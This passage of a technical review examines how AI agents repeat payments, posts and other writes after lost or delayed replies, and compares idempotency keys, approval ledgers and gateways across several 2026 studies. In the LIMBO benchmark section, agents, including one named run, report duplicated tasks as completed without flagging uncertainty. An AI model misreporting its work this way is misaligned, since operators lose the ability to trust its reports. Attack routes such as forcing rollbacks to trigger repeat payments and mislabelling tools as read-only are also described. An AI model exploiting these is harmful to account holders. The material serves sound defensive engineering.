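Zhi and colleagues also tested a simpler gateway that checked only whether the result and the current task concerned the same object. It stopped cross-task replay, because an approval for one report did not match a task about another. It failed completely when the agent had already shared a report and received the old approval for the same report again. The names matched both times, so the gateway allowed both shares.

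The check also allowed the forbidden action in all ten stale-context trials and all ten wrong-order trials. The recorded rate of wrong final states in these trials was still zero, because the test reset the files before measuring it. Zhi and colleagues warn against reading the zero as a success.

OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in values their code already has, such as the order number in a refund. If the shop's code supplies "1182", a stray approval for order 1183 cannot redirect the money, but the agent can still refund order 1182 twice.

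### How an old result could get there

The study measures what agents do with a misplaced result, not how often they receive one. Zhi and colleagues built the three delivery routes themselves and describe them as controlled versions, not copies of production systems. An attacker who could write to a real shop's recovery database would often find it easier to write a false approval than to replay an old result. Replay is more useful to someone who can redirect or repeat results but cannot forge them, perhaps because the tool signs them.

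Software faults can also misdirect results without an attacker. GitHub's *@modelcontextprotocol/sdk has cross-client data leak via shared server/transport instance reuse* (2026) describes such a fault in MCP's TypeScript library. Clients number their requests upward from zero, so two clients often use the same number. If a server handled both through one shared connection object, the second request overwrote the record of the first, and an answer could go to the wrong client. Version 1.26.0 raises an error instead. GitLab's *mcp-handler has a tool response leak across concurrent client sessions* (2026) lists another package that inherited the fault.

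Call-identifier binding could fail to catch this fault. The misdirected answer has the same number as the request the second client is waiting on, so a gateway that compared only those numbers would accept it. The identifiers therefore have to be unique across all clients and tasks.

Rapid7's *CVE-2026-48121* describes a flaw in a library that stores agents' session checkpoints in a MongoDB database. An attacker could send a database operator where the library expected an identifier and get back another customer's saved state. This leak does not by itself put an old result into a victim's task.

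An attacker may not need access to the stored data. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Safe to Resume?* that an ordinary rollback can cause a genuine check result to be applied to the wrong object. If an agent cleans infected files, scans them and then has to restore the earlier versions, it may still have the passing scan result. The attacker only has to influence the workflow and cause an error that leads someone to roll back. *ACRFence* (2026) considers a malicious outside service that crashes the agent, and an employee who misuses the rewind feature. Both seem more realistic than an attacker who can choose any old result and deliver it at will.

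### What the checks block by mistake

A gateway that blocks every action would also have no wrong final states, so Zhi and colleagues tested each defence in two phases. They first replayed the old result, then turned replay off, put the system into a state where the action was allowed, and had the agent get a fresh result and finish the task. The false-refusal rate is the share of trials in which the gateway blocked the legitimate action in the second phase. The recovery rate is the share in which it blocked the replay and the legitimate action then succeeded. All three defences had a false-refusal rate of 0% and a recovery rate of 100%.

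This was an easy test because nothing else was changing while the agent worked. The results also exclude trials in which the second phase did not finish, so cases where a defence left the agent stuck might not have been counted.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested harmless changes directly in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. For 16 kinds of infrastructure operation on a PostgreSQL database, they changed the data just before the agent's write. Some changes, such as a failed validation, made the action unsafe, while others, such as an update to an audit record, did not.

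| Check at the moment of writing | Harmless changes that blocked the action |
| --- | --- |
| Has anything in the system changed? | 100% |
| Has this record changed? | 80% |
| Do the conditions for this action still hold? | 0% |

The 80% partly reflects the mix of changes in the test, since the check blocks every change to the record and ignores other changes. World-state epochs should do better if their numbers go up only after relevant events, but then the developer has to identify all of those events. All three checks prevented unsafe writes under the conditions the researchers had specified, but the third missed all five hazards outside those conditions.

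Zheng and colleagues also found that the software should store the version number of the record the agent read. When they relied on the number the model wrote into its request, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write, because some models often wrote the wrong number. No decisions led to an unsafe write when the software stored the number.

For the refund, the payment tool could check that order 1182 has a current approval for $80 and no earlier refund. An unrelated note on the order would not block the payment. But the customer would get the money twice if their bank had already reversed the card payment and the developer had not thought to check for that.

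## Repeated writes after a lost or late reply

A payment tool that checks order 1182 for an earlier refund can find only a refund that has already gone through. Suppose that at 10:30:00 the agent asks the tool to refund $80, and 30 seconds later the agent's software reports a timeout. The refund could be in any of three states.

| What happened | What an immediate check shows | What the agent should do |
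| --- | --- | --- |
| The request got lost and never ran | No refund | Send it again |
| The service paid, but the reply got lost | A refund | Nothing |
| The request is still in flight and will run at 10:31:30 | No refund | Not send it again |

The check reveals a payment that has already happened, but it can't distinguish a lost request from a delayed one.

Replies get lost in ordinary use. In a LiveKit support thread, *MCP tool timeout error even though tool calls succeed*, a developer describes an agent that told its user that calendar calls had failed. The logs showed timeouts, but the events were in the calendar. The advice was to raise two time limits, which makes timeouts rarer but doesn't help the agent find out whether a timed-out call succeeded.

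### How Stripe handles a repeated request

Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells clients to generate an idempotency key for each operation and send it with every attempt, so that Stripe can recognise a repeat. For most of Stripe's existing API, known as v1, the result of a repeat depends on what the client resends and when.

| Second request | What Stripe does |
| --- | --- |
| Same key and details, after the first attempt has finished | Returns the saved reply, marked as a replay |
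| Same key, but $85 instead of $80 | Rejects it |
| Same key, while the first attempt is still running | Returns a conflict error, and the client should wait and use the same key again |
| Same key, after Stripe has deleted it | Treats it as a new operation |
| A new key | Treats it as a new operation |

Stripe keeps idempotency keys for its v1 API for at least 24 hours. If the agent still doesn't know by then whether the refund went through, it should not retry with the old key or a new one. Someone has to look up the refund, check Stripe's webhooks or ask its support staff.

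An idempotency key can prevent a second payment without showing whether the first one worked. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, v1 of the API saves the first reply, even a "500" server error, and returns it for every retry with the same key. The payment may have succeeded despite that error. Under the newer v2 rules in Stripe's *API v2 overview*, Stripe reruns failed work on a retry without repeating its side effects, and keys work for 30 days.

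Other companies stop recognising keys much sooner. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of 30 minutes, and Nuvei's *Idempotency support* gives 15. If the refund agent crashed at 10:30 and retried with the same key at 10:50, Nuvei would treat the retry as a new payment.

APIs also differ in where they expect the idempotency key, with PayPal using a header called PayPal-Request-Id and Square using the request body. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) proposes a common header and common errors, with code 422 when a key is reused with different details and 409 when a repeat arrives while the first request is still running. It is still an IETF working-group draft, and the latest version, from 22 October 2026, expires on 25 April 2027. The group is still discussing what a server should return for a repeat that arrives after the first request has finished.

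The draft leaves the retention period to each service and warns that a client can't assume a service will support the header. A service that ignores the header will make the payment again. Someone who guesses another customer's key might also receive that customer's saved reply, so Jena and colleagues recommend looking up each key together with something else that identifies the client, much as an MCP server should look up a session together with its user.

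### Nine models and a ledger of side effects

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured what agents do after a lost or late reply. Its benchmark, LIMBO, simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. The full study covers nine models and 25,930 runs, and also tests three production harnesses, which are programs that run a model as an agent.

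The tasks resemble ordinary office work, such as announcing a software release on two platforms and emailing a summary. In each run, LIMBO could inject one of twelve faults. Some were unambiguous, such as an outage, while others made the outcome unclear, such as a timeout returned after the service had sent the email. A ledger recorded every change, and Li counted a duplicate even if the agent later undid it.

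LIMBO's refund tool can't pay twice, because it refunds a whole charge and rejects a second attempt. Its tools for sending emails and posting on social media are more like a tool that sends $80 each time an agent calls it.

In the main experiment, all nine models used the same minimal harness. The table gives the share of runs with a duplicate.

| Model | Lost reply, false error or half-finished batch | Request ran late | Service received it twice |
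| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% |

Li treats the first six as frontier models. Together they produced a duplicate in 0.5% of runs after a lost reply, because they nearly always checked before resending. Their rate rose to 8% after a false error, where the service did the work but returned a server error. It was 56% when the original request ran late and 74% when the network delivered the request twice. GPT-5.4 mini and MAI-Code 1.1 Flash produced duplicates in 18% of runs after a lost reply and 47% after a false error. Li left GPT-4.1 out of the combined figures because it completed only 87%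 of its runs.

When a request is delivered twice, the agent sees an ordinary success and has no reason to check anything. Only an idempotency key on the original request prevents the duplicate. The eight models in the combined figures have almost identical rates because the result depends on whether the tool accepts a key, and in LIMBO only two of the eleven kinds of write that need a key accept one. The 74% therefore mostly reflects Li's mix of tools. Li thinks this mix is, if anything, more favourable than many real APIs, but an organisation whose tools all accept keys should do far better.

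### How careful agents still posted twice

Late requests caused duplicate writes even when agents behaved sensibly. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to post a release announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement and posted it again. The original request then ran, 90 seconds after Claude had sent it, so the announcement appeared twice. Claude reported the task as completed. When GPT-6 Astra met the same fault, it asked the human operator instead of posting again, and the announcement appeared once.

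Waiting before the check often didn't prevent duplicates. LIMBO's folder of sent emails can lag by two minutes, so an email that goes out 90 seconds after the request may not appear there until 210 seconds after the request. An agent that gets a timeout at 30 seconds and then waits the full two minutes checks at 150 seconds, finds nothing and sends the email again. In the main experiment, agents waited at least a minute before resending in 123 of the late-request runs, and all of them ended with a duplicate.

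Frontier models duplicated 13% of writes on the platform where they could not check whether a write had succeeded, against 28% to 31% of the non-idempotent writes they could check. When they could not check, they usually asked the operator. LIMBO's operator always knows the correct answer and replies within 15 simulated minutes, so the test favours asking for help. The result still shows that a misleading check can lead to more duplicates than having no check.

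Agents rarely warned of duplicates in their final reports. They reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 runs that produced a duplicate, and in 80% they also listed no operation as uncertain. An employee reading such a report would have no reason to look for a second $80.

Real instructions may also be less explicit than Li's, which ended with a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence for six of the models, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a check could resolve and from 58% to 71% on late requests. Most of the increase on resolvable faults came from the weaker models.

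The choice of harness made little difference to the duplicate rate, which was 27% to 30% with the production harnesses GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI, and 26% with the minimal harness. However, Li also tested software that silently resent failed requests before the model saw the error, as some client libraries do. The share of runs in which every action happened exactly once then fell from 72% to 50%. The choice of harness would therefore matter a great deal if one resent payment requests in this way.

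### Why checking cannot guarantee one refund

Suppose a payment tool doesn't accept idempotency keys, and an agent must get a refund paid within ten minutes even if its first request is lost. The agent can check the list of refunds as often as it likes, but a refund can take up to two minutes to appear there. Li proves that if a request can stay in flight indefinitely, no amount of checking lets the agent guarantee the refund without risking a second one.

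1. Suppose the first request got lost. Only another request can pay the customer, so the agent sends one within ten minutes.
2. Now suppose the first request is delayed and will run after 13 minutes. Until then, every check shows no refund, just as if the request were lost.
3. The agent has seen the same timeout and the same empty lists in both cases, so it sends the second request in this case too.
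4. After 13 minutes the first request runs as well, and the customer has $160.

Giving the agent an hour instead of ten minutes doesn't help, because the request might then take longer than an hour. In general, if the agent finishes within time T and the list lags by λ, a request delayed by more than T + λ produces a duplicate. The proof also covers agents that choose at random, since agents with identical evidence have the same chance of resending at any moment.

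The agent can avoid a duplicate write if the service guarantees that every request finishes within some time Δ. The agent then waits for Δ + λ, checks once whether the write went through, and can trust the answer. It can also ask a person or report that it doesn't know the outcome. That is safe, but the customer may wait for a refund that never started.

A stable key prevents duplicate payments because the delayed request and every retry carry the same key, and the service acts on each key at most once. It pays the customer when the first copy arrives and returns the saved result for any others. If the agent keeps sending copies until it receives a reply, at least one copy arrives, so the service pays the customer exactly once.

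The service has to keep the key until the last copy of the request has arrived. Suppose the agent uses Nuvei, and its retry pays the customer at 10:31 while the original request is still delayed. If the original arrives at 10:50, Nuvei will no longer have the key and will pay again. The service also has to record the key together with the payment, because a crash between the two steps could otherwise cause another payment. Similarly, the shop must save a webhook's identifier together with the job it starts.

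### What keys on every write changed

Li then gave every non-idempotent write in LIMBO a key parameter, changed nothing else, and tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and MAI-Code 1.1 Flash. The results aren't directly comparable with those for the six frontier models, partly because MAI-Code makes up a quarter of the sample. The table again gives the share of runs with a duplicate.

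| Fault | Original tools | Keys available on every write | Keys available, with a guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The reply got lost | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| The service returned an error after doing the work | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| The request ran late | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| A batch stopped halfway | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| The service received the request twice | 74% | 7% | 0% |

The agents attached keys in 98% of the runs with a fault, without any software forcing them to. Their overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

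The guard is a layer of fewer than 200 lines of code between the model and its tools. It attaches keys where a tool accepts them, checks before resending, and blocks a repeat it can't check. With the original tools, it eliminated duplicates after lost replies, false errors and partial batches. It did not reduce duplicates from double deliveries, and the duplicate rate for late requests rose from 61% to 68%.

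Part of that rise came from GPT-6 Sol. The model was told that the guard would check before any identical retry. It then asked the operator in only 3% of late-request runs, down from 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The guard's check couldn't detect a delayed request either. A developer who adds such a layer should therefore be careful how they describe its protection to the model.

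### Waiting instead of using keys

Li compared keys with a layer that waits for a fixed time before checking and resending. Li tested the same four models on requests that always ran 90 seconds late, and then on requests whose delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours. The table shows the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once and the average simulated length of a run.

| Method | Always 90 seconds late | 40 seconds to two hours late |
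| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent decides for itself | 39%, 2.9 minutes | 34%, 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43%, 3.2 minutes | 42%, 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 2 minutes, then check | 99%, 3.8 minutes | Not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99%, 6.2 minutes | 67%, 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | Not tested | 84%, 49.9 minutes |
| Keys available on every write | 91%, 0.9 minutes | 92%, 0.9 minutes |
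| Keys available, with the guard | 93%, 1.5 minutes | 94%, 1.5 minutes |

Waiting two minutes did better than keys when the delay was always 90 seconds. A developer whose payment provider promises to finish or drop every request within two minutes could reasonably choose that wait. But with the variable delay, even an hour's wait did worse than keys and made the average run more than 30 times as long as with the guard. The exact figures depend on the delays Li chose, but if the delay has no limit, any fixed wait will be too short for some requests.

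Keys didn't prevent every duplicate because agents didn't always use them consistently. Li found no duplicates among 432 retries of late requests that reused the original key. Another 56 retries followed a first attempt that had no key, and 68% of them produced a duplicate. Adding a key to the retry can't prevent this, because the delayed original has none. In two more cases, the model made a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates.

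### Checking before every retry

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a wrapper that sends each request with a key and runs a check before every retry. If the reply is ambiguous, the wrapper waits briefly and checks whether the intended result exists. It resends the request only if the result is missing. If the check is inconclusive, it waits and checks again while it has attempts left.

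Tests of the wrapper used one small model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, in 300 simulated runs of two tasks. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault level, the wrapper cut duplicates on that task from 72% to 20% of runs and raised the success rate from 64% to 100%. On the other task, recording an invoice, it cut duplicates from 76% to 20%.

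The comparison somewhat overstates the wrapper's benefit, because the researchers had told the unprotected agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys. Li ran a version of the same method on the four models in the key experiment and found much less improvement. The share of runs with exactly one of each action rose from 59% to 62% for MAI-Code. It changed by no more than one percentage point for the stronger models, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, because they were already checking on their own.

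In a separate test, Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tried a version that checked but never retried. It had fewer duplicates than the full wrapper (20% against 28%) and a higher success rate. The difference is too small to show that never retrying is better, but the result suggests that most of the benefit came from the check.

### Making a key that stays the same

The wrapper computes each key from four pieces of information:

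k = hash(agent, action, payload, time bucket)

The payload is the content of the request, and the time bucket is the period in which the request is made. Suppose each bucket lasts five minutes. The agent first asks for the refund at 10:34:50, in the bucket from 10:30 to 10:35. It gets a timeout and tries again at 10:35:20, in the next bucket. If the software recomputes the key, the retry gets a different one and the customer gets another $80.

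The wrapper avoids this during its own retry because it computes the key once and uses it for both attempts. The risk remains when the model makes a new tool call or the program restarts. If the first attempt happens at a random time, a retry 30 seconds later has a 10% chance of falling into a new five-minute bucket. With one-hour buckets, the chance is about 0.8%.

But longer buckets are more likely to merge two legitimate payments. Suppose a customer bought two kettles on order 1182, both broke, and the shop approves a separate $80 refund for each. If the agent sends two identical requests two minutes apart, they have a 60% chance of falling into the same five-minute bucket and getting the same key. With one-hour buckets, the chance is about 97%. If the keys match, the service answers the second request with the first result, so the agent treats both refunds as paid while the customer is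 $80 short.

No bucket length solves both problems, because the time of a request doesn't show whether it is a retry. The shop can avoid guessing if every attempt uses the same key, stored with the approved refund.

| Situation | Hash with a five-minute bucket | Key stored with the approved refund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A retry falls into the next bucket | New key, so a second payment | Same key, so no second payment |
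| The model rewords the note on the refund | New key, so a second payment | Same key, so no second payment |
| Another agent takes over after a crash | New key, so a second payment | Same key, so no second payment |
| The shop owes two identical refunds | Possibly the same key, so one payment | Two keys, so two payments |

The software should store the full request too. If the model rewords the note and the software sends the new wording under the old key, Stripe will reject the request because the details have changed. This prevents a second payment but doesn't show whether the first one succeeded. Resending the original request would return the saved reply.

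Stripe's client libraries can generate idempotency keys automatically, but an agent developer shouldn't rely on that alone. An automatic key covers only the retries that the library makes within one call. When a model calls the refund tool again, the library starts a new call, which the earlier key doesn't cover. Stripe therefore tells developers whose applications retry across separate calls or restarts to save a key for the operation and supply it themselves.

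The software must also reliably tell a retry from a new refund. Li suggests that the harness keep one key for each intended action and replace any different key the model supplies on a retry. For payments, the model could pass only the approved refund's identifier, and the software could look up the amount, customer and key. The model then couldn't create a second refund by choosing a new key. But a program that creates several refund records from one approval could still pay several times.

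### What MCP leaves to the tool

MCP lets a server label a tool as idempotent, but the label is only a hint. In slides for an MCP developer conference, Munjal shows a refund tool with this label and calls the label "the lie" because nothing verifies or enforces it. If a client trusts the label and resends the request after a timeout, the customer may be refunded twice, for a total of $160.

Munjal also describes five layers of software that may each retry independently. If each layer tries the one below it up to three times, one tool call could become as many as 3⁵ = 243 requests. All of them would need the same key.

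The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) made it harder to recover a lost reply. Previously, a client whose connection broke could reconnect and retrieve the messages it had missed, if the server supported that. The new version removed this feature. To get the result, a client must now send a new request with a new request ID, so the server can't use the ID to recognise a retry.

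There is no standard field for an idempotency key either. In March 2026, a developer proposed one for the official Python library in pull request 2338 (MarlzRana, 2026, *wip*). It would have let the client retry with the same key after a timeout. A maintainer closed it the same day because the library can't add a field before the protocol does. The maintainer said the project had left idempotency keys to a future proposal, which nobody had yet filed.

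The July version didn't add the field, so a standard key is unlikely before the next release in March 2027. The project's March 2026 roadmap listed retry rules for failed tasks as a gap, but this referred to MCP's feature for long-running work, not ordinary tool calls.

In guidance from May 2026, the US National Security Agency noted the same gap. TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* reports that the agency wrote that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP" and left it to the message queue and to JSON-RPC, the message format MCP uses. JSON-RPC doesn't fill the gap because it doesn't require a server to reject a repeated request.

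For now, a payment tool can define its own key as an ordinary argument. ExMCP, the Elixir library, can add such a key to a tool call before the first attempt and reuse it for any retries. If the call already contains a different key, the library reports an error instead of replacing it. With its cautious retry setting, the library reports "outcome unknown" after a broken connection unless the developer has marked the call as safe to repeat. The payment tool still has to detect a repeated key and avoid paying again.

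## One approval used for several actions

An idempotency key stops a payment service from paying the same refund record twice. It does not help if the shop's own software turns one approval into two records, each with its own key. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this semantic replay, in which the software carries out an approved action more often than the person allowed, even though no token is used twice.

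### Two single-use tokens for one $500 transfer

Their example is an agent with permission to transfer $500 once.

1. The user confirms the transfer.
2. The issuer, a service that turns confirmations into tokens, creates a single-use token, z₁.
3. The agent presents z₁, the bank moves $500, and the issuer marks z₁ as used.
4. The bank's reply gets lost, so the agent asks for permission to make the same transfer.
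5. The issuer keeps track only of which tokens are used up. The user's confirmation still looks valid, so the issuer creates a second token, z₂.
6. Nobody has used z₂ before, so the bank moves another $500.

The single-use rule worked correctly throughout. It would have caught anyone who presented z₁ again, but the agent never did.

Users sometimes give one approval that covers many actions. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that several production coding agents store approvals as rules that later tasks or sessions can reuse. The $500 case is different because the user agreed to one transfer and got two.

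### What counts as one approval

Xu and colleagues define an approval by three things, none of which is a token.

| Part | For the $500 transfer |
| --- | --- |
| The action | The user, the operation, all its details and the account it affects |
| The confirmation event | The user's particular click, which has its own identifier |
| The budget | The number of times the action may happen, here one |

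The record also states which agent may use the approval and in which session. Changing the agent or session doesn't create a new approval, so transferring the approval to another agent after a crash doesn't make another $500 available.

Including the confirmation event solves the problem of the customer with two broken kettles. If the employee approves two $80 refunds, the actions are identical but the clicks are different, so the shop has two approvals and pays twice. But the admin console has to treat a double click, or answers to two copies of the same question, as one event, or one decision will produce two approvals. The employee could also give one approval that is valid for two refunds.

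For an approval with budget b, Xu and colleagues set three bounds:

- **Issuance:** the issuer makes at most b uses available.
- **Admission:** at most b uses start.
- **Effects:** the action happens at most b times in the outside world.

In the $500 example, b is 1 and all three counts reach 2. The shop can enforce the first two bounds in its own database, but the third also depends on the bank.

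### A crash at each step

Xu and colleagues built CapLease, which keeps a ledger of approvals. The ledger allows only one record per combination of action and confirmation event, so an agent that asks again gets the existing record instead of a new use. Each permitted use then goes through three states.

1. **Issued.** The use is available, and the user can still revoke it.
2. **Prepared.** One program has claimed the use. The ledger gives it an idempotency key computed from the record's identifier, the number of the use and the tool. If several programs try to claim the use at the same moment, only one succeeds. That program then calls the bank with the key.
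3. **Committed.** The bank has returned a receipt containing the same key, and the ledger has recorded it.

Suppose the software crashes during the $500 transfer.

| When it crashes | What the ledger contains | What happens afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before Issued | Nothing | The agent asks again, and the ledger creates its first record |
| Between Issued and Prepared | One available use | The agent asks again and gets the same record |
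| After Prepared, before the bank pays | A claimed use and its key | The software sends the request with that key, and the bank pays |
| After the bank pays, before Committed | A claimed use and its key | The software sends the request with that key, and the bank returns its earlier result |
| After Committed | A completed use | The agent asks again and finds no use left |

The software cannot determine whether it crashed just before or just after the payment, because the ledger entry is the same either way. It has to resend the request, which is safe only if the bank recognises the key. If the bank ignores keys, the ledger can show one use issued and one admitted while $1,000 has left the account. Xu and colleagues tested this case as a control and got duplicate effects.

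The bank also has to keep the key until the software recovers. Over a long weekend, that could take longer than the 24 hours of key storage that Stripe's older API guarantees.

The software still needs help from the bank, whether it saves its record before or after acting. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and caused a failure between the action and the saving of the record. Of these, 90 recovered wrongly when the software acted first, which risks repeating the action, and 93 did when it saved the record first, which risks skipping the action.

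An attacker can cause such a failure deliberately. In another test, the agent software LangGraph paid an approved invoice and then requested a receipt from a service the attacker controlled. The service returned an error, so LangGraph went back to its last checkpoint, which recorded the invoice as approved but unpaid, and paid it again.

CapLease also lets users revoke an approval only before a program claims the use. After that, the payment may already be on its way, so the software continues with the existing key.

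Xu and colleagues tested the ledger with 12,000 schedules that killed and restarted its processes at twelve points. No used approval became available again and no extra use started. When the receiving service recognised keys, no action happened twice. They also tested budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10, and legitimate requests could use the full budget each time, so the ledger did not achieve safety by refusing everything. The three transitions together took 0.92 milliseconds on average, a negligible delay for a payment.

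### How often agents ask again

Xu and colleagues measured how often agents repeat a request by giving three families of language models 282 high-risk actions. Each action ended in one of four kinds of uncertainty, and they ran every combination three times, for 10,152 runs. They counted a repeat when the agent proposed an equivalent action again.

| What went wrong | Runs with an equivalent repeat |
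| --- | --- |
| The acknowledgement got lost | 58% |
| The call timed out | 46% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31% |
| Another agent took over, or the agent restarted | 24% |

The overall repeat rate was 39.8% (4,036 repeats), ranging from 36% to 44% across the three model families. This rate gives each kind of uncertainty equal weight, so a company where most problems are restarts should expect a lower rate. An issuer that tracked only tokens rejected every old token but issued a new one for all 4,036 repeats. CapLease issued no new tokens for these repeats, and the legitimate first action always succeeded.

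These rates don't necessarily conflict with Li's finding that frontier models duplicated only 0.5% of writes after a lost reply, because Li counted completed duplicates and Xu and colleagues counted requests. If the ledger answers a repeated request by returning the old record, the request adds to Xu's 39.8% without causing a duplicate.

That doesn't explain the whole gap, because many of the repeats would have caused duplicates without a ledger. The models and instructions also differed. Li told agents to do everything exactly once, and the weakest model still duplicated far more often than the strongest, so a 58% repeat rate in another test is not surprising. The 39.8% shows that repeated requests are common enough to design for, but it doesn't estimate how many customers would be paid twice.

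In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) asked models to recover from a timeout, then worked out the result of each decision in three situations: the original request had failed, was still running, or had succeeded but was not yet visible. In one test, the prompt included a second, invalid idempotency key labelled "Candidate recovery key", and GPT-5.6 Luna retried with it in 11 of 40 decisions. All 11 retries gave the right result if the original request had failed, but created a duplicate in the other two situations. A test that included only failed requests would have counted all 11 as successes.

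Counting only duplicates can also miss unfinished work. Two other labels for the invalid key led to no duplicates, but Luna completed the task safely in 39 of 40 decisions with one label and only 22 of 40 with the other.

### Why other defences allowed the second transfer

Xu and colleagues compared CapLease with existing defences on 282 workflows. Each workflow contained four failures: an unauthorised first action, a change to the approved details, a new token for an old approval and a second use of the same token. The results therefore show which failures each defence covers, but not how often they occur.

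Three of the defences check whether an action is allowed. Progent applies rules about what each tool may do, PACT tracks where each detail of a request came from, and AIRGuard checks the agent's authority just before it acts. A fourth, *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026), issues a signed grant for one exact operation. The table shows how often each failure got through.

| Defence | Unauthorised first action | Changed details | New token for an old approval | Same token used twice |
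| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progent | 11% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CapLease alone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CapLease with an authority check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CapLease alone does not check whether the first action should happen. If an attacker tricks the agent into requesting a transfer and nothing else checks the request, CapLease allows the transfer once and only blocks repeats.

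SUDP was designed to let an agent use a secret, such as a bank's API key, without ever holding it.

1. The agent proposes the exact transfer to a custodian, the program that holds the key.
2. The custodian issues a random value that it will accept only once.
3. The user's own device displays the transfer. If the user agrees, the device signs a hash that covers both the random value and the transfer.
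4. The custodian uses up the random value, checks the signature and makes the transfer itself.

Someone who copies the grant can't redeem it again, because the custodian has already used up the grant's random value. The user can also set how many times the custodian may act on a grant. For low-risk tasks such as reading an inbox, Yu and colleagues suggest allowing unlimited use until the grant expires.

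That limit applies to each grant separately, though. When the agent asks again after a lost reply, the custodian issues a new grant with a new random value and its own limit, and nothing links the two grants. In the test by Xu and colleagues, both grants came from the same user confirmation.

The 100% in the table probably makes SUDP look weaker than it would be with a person approving each transfer. Yu and colleagues require a new signature for every grant, so the user would see a second request for $500 and could refuse it. The weakness matters more if an agent signs on the user's behalf, which Yu and colleagues allow. They leave the approval policy to whoever runs the system, and a program that signs whenever it finds a confirmation on file would approve the transfer twice.

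A person might also approve the second request, thinking the first transfer had failed. CapLease would not prevent this either, because a new confirmation creates a new approval. The approval screen should therefore show any earlier payment.

### An ordinary ledger worked just as well

CapLease gives the agent a signed document that lists the action, the confirmation, the budget and the expiry time. To test whether this document mattered, Xu and colleagues built a second version, Server Ledger, which kept the same records and three states but gave the agent only an authenticated reference to the record. Server Ledger also allowed none of the four failures in the 282 workflows and matched CapLease in tests of concurrent use, delegation, revocation and crash recovery.

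As with MCP's requestState, the protection therefore comes from the record on the server rather than the token's design. A signed document can still be useful when several programs need to read an approval's limits, but they must check the ledger before acting. A shop that already stores refunds in a database could add a table of approvals and a rule against duplicate entries, without adopting a new token format.

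The ledger should also return a reason when it refuses an action. On 100 tasks that included an attack, the share that agents completed safely rose from 9% to 37% with structured feedback, and to 55% when the agent used the stated reason to plan again. For a repeated refund, the most useful reason would be that the customer already received the $80 at 10:31.

### Recognising the same action in different words

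The ledger can return the existing record only if it can match the repeated request to the earlier one. An agent might ask to send "$500" to Bob, then "500.00 USD" to Bob's account number. CapLease uses rules written for each tool to convert requests into a standard form, and rejects any that remain ambiguous.

Xu and colleagues tested this on 27 high-risk tools, with 324 pairs of equivalent calls and 324 pairs whose effects differed. The tool-specific rules reduced missed equivalents from 45 pairs (13.9%) to three (0.9%) and never treated two different actions as the same. Because the test included only 324 pairs with different effects, the true rate of that second error on similar calls could still be as high as about 0.9%.

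If the rules fail to recognise a reworded request as equivalent to the original, that alone should not move the money, because the ledger also checks that the user's confirmation covers the exact action. It would reject the reworded request or ask the user to confirm again, and the user might then approve what looks like a new transfer. It would be more dangerous for the rules to give Bob's account and another customer's account the same standard form, because an approval to pay one could then authorise a payment to the other.

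Someone also has to write these rules for every tool and update them when the tool changes. *ACRFence* proposes that a small language model compare the requests instead, ignoring details such as timestamps and looking for changes to the amount or recipient. That would save work, but an attacker might be able to fool the model, and the paper includes no implementation.

The same paper shows why comparing reference numbers is not enough. In its experiment, an agent was restored ten times to a point just before a bank transfer. Each time, the agent created a new reference number, and the bank made the transfer again. Ten runs without a restore produced no duplicates.

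### Tools with the wrong description

CapLease also relies on correct tool descriptions. Xu and colleagues tested this on 9,584 security cases. With correct descriptions, no unsafe action got through. When they marked tools that change something as read-only, 97.1% of the cases ended in an unsafe action. The authority check before the ledger treats such a tool as harmless, so a transfer marked as a lookup may never need approval. Treating outside text as the user's own instruction led to unsafe actions in 94.1% of cases, while leaving out the organisation's policy did so in only 1.5%.

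Signing a description stops an attacker from changing it later. In a test of 27 high-risk tools, every attempt to downgrade a tool's label succeeded when the description was unsigned and failed when it was signed. But signing can't correct a mistake the writer made. In MCP, the description normally comes from the tool's own server, so a shop should decide for itself which tools can move money.

### A ledger restored from a backup

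Xu and colleagues assume that the ledger never returns to an older state. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) examines the same assumption for robots that carry out signed missions, and defines replay as a game between an attacker and a referee.

1. The referee issues a signed mission, for example to deliver a package to Room 101.
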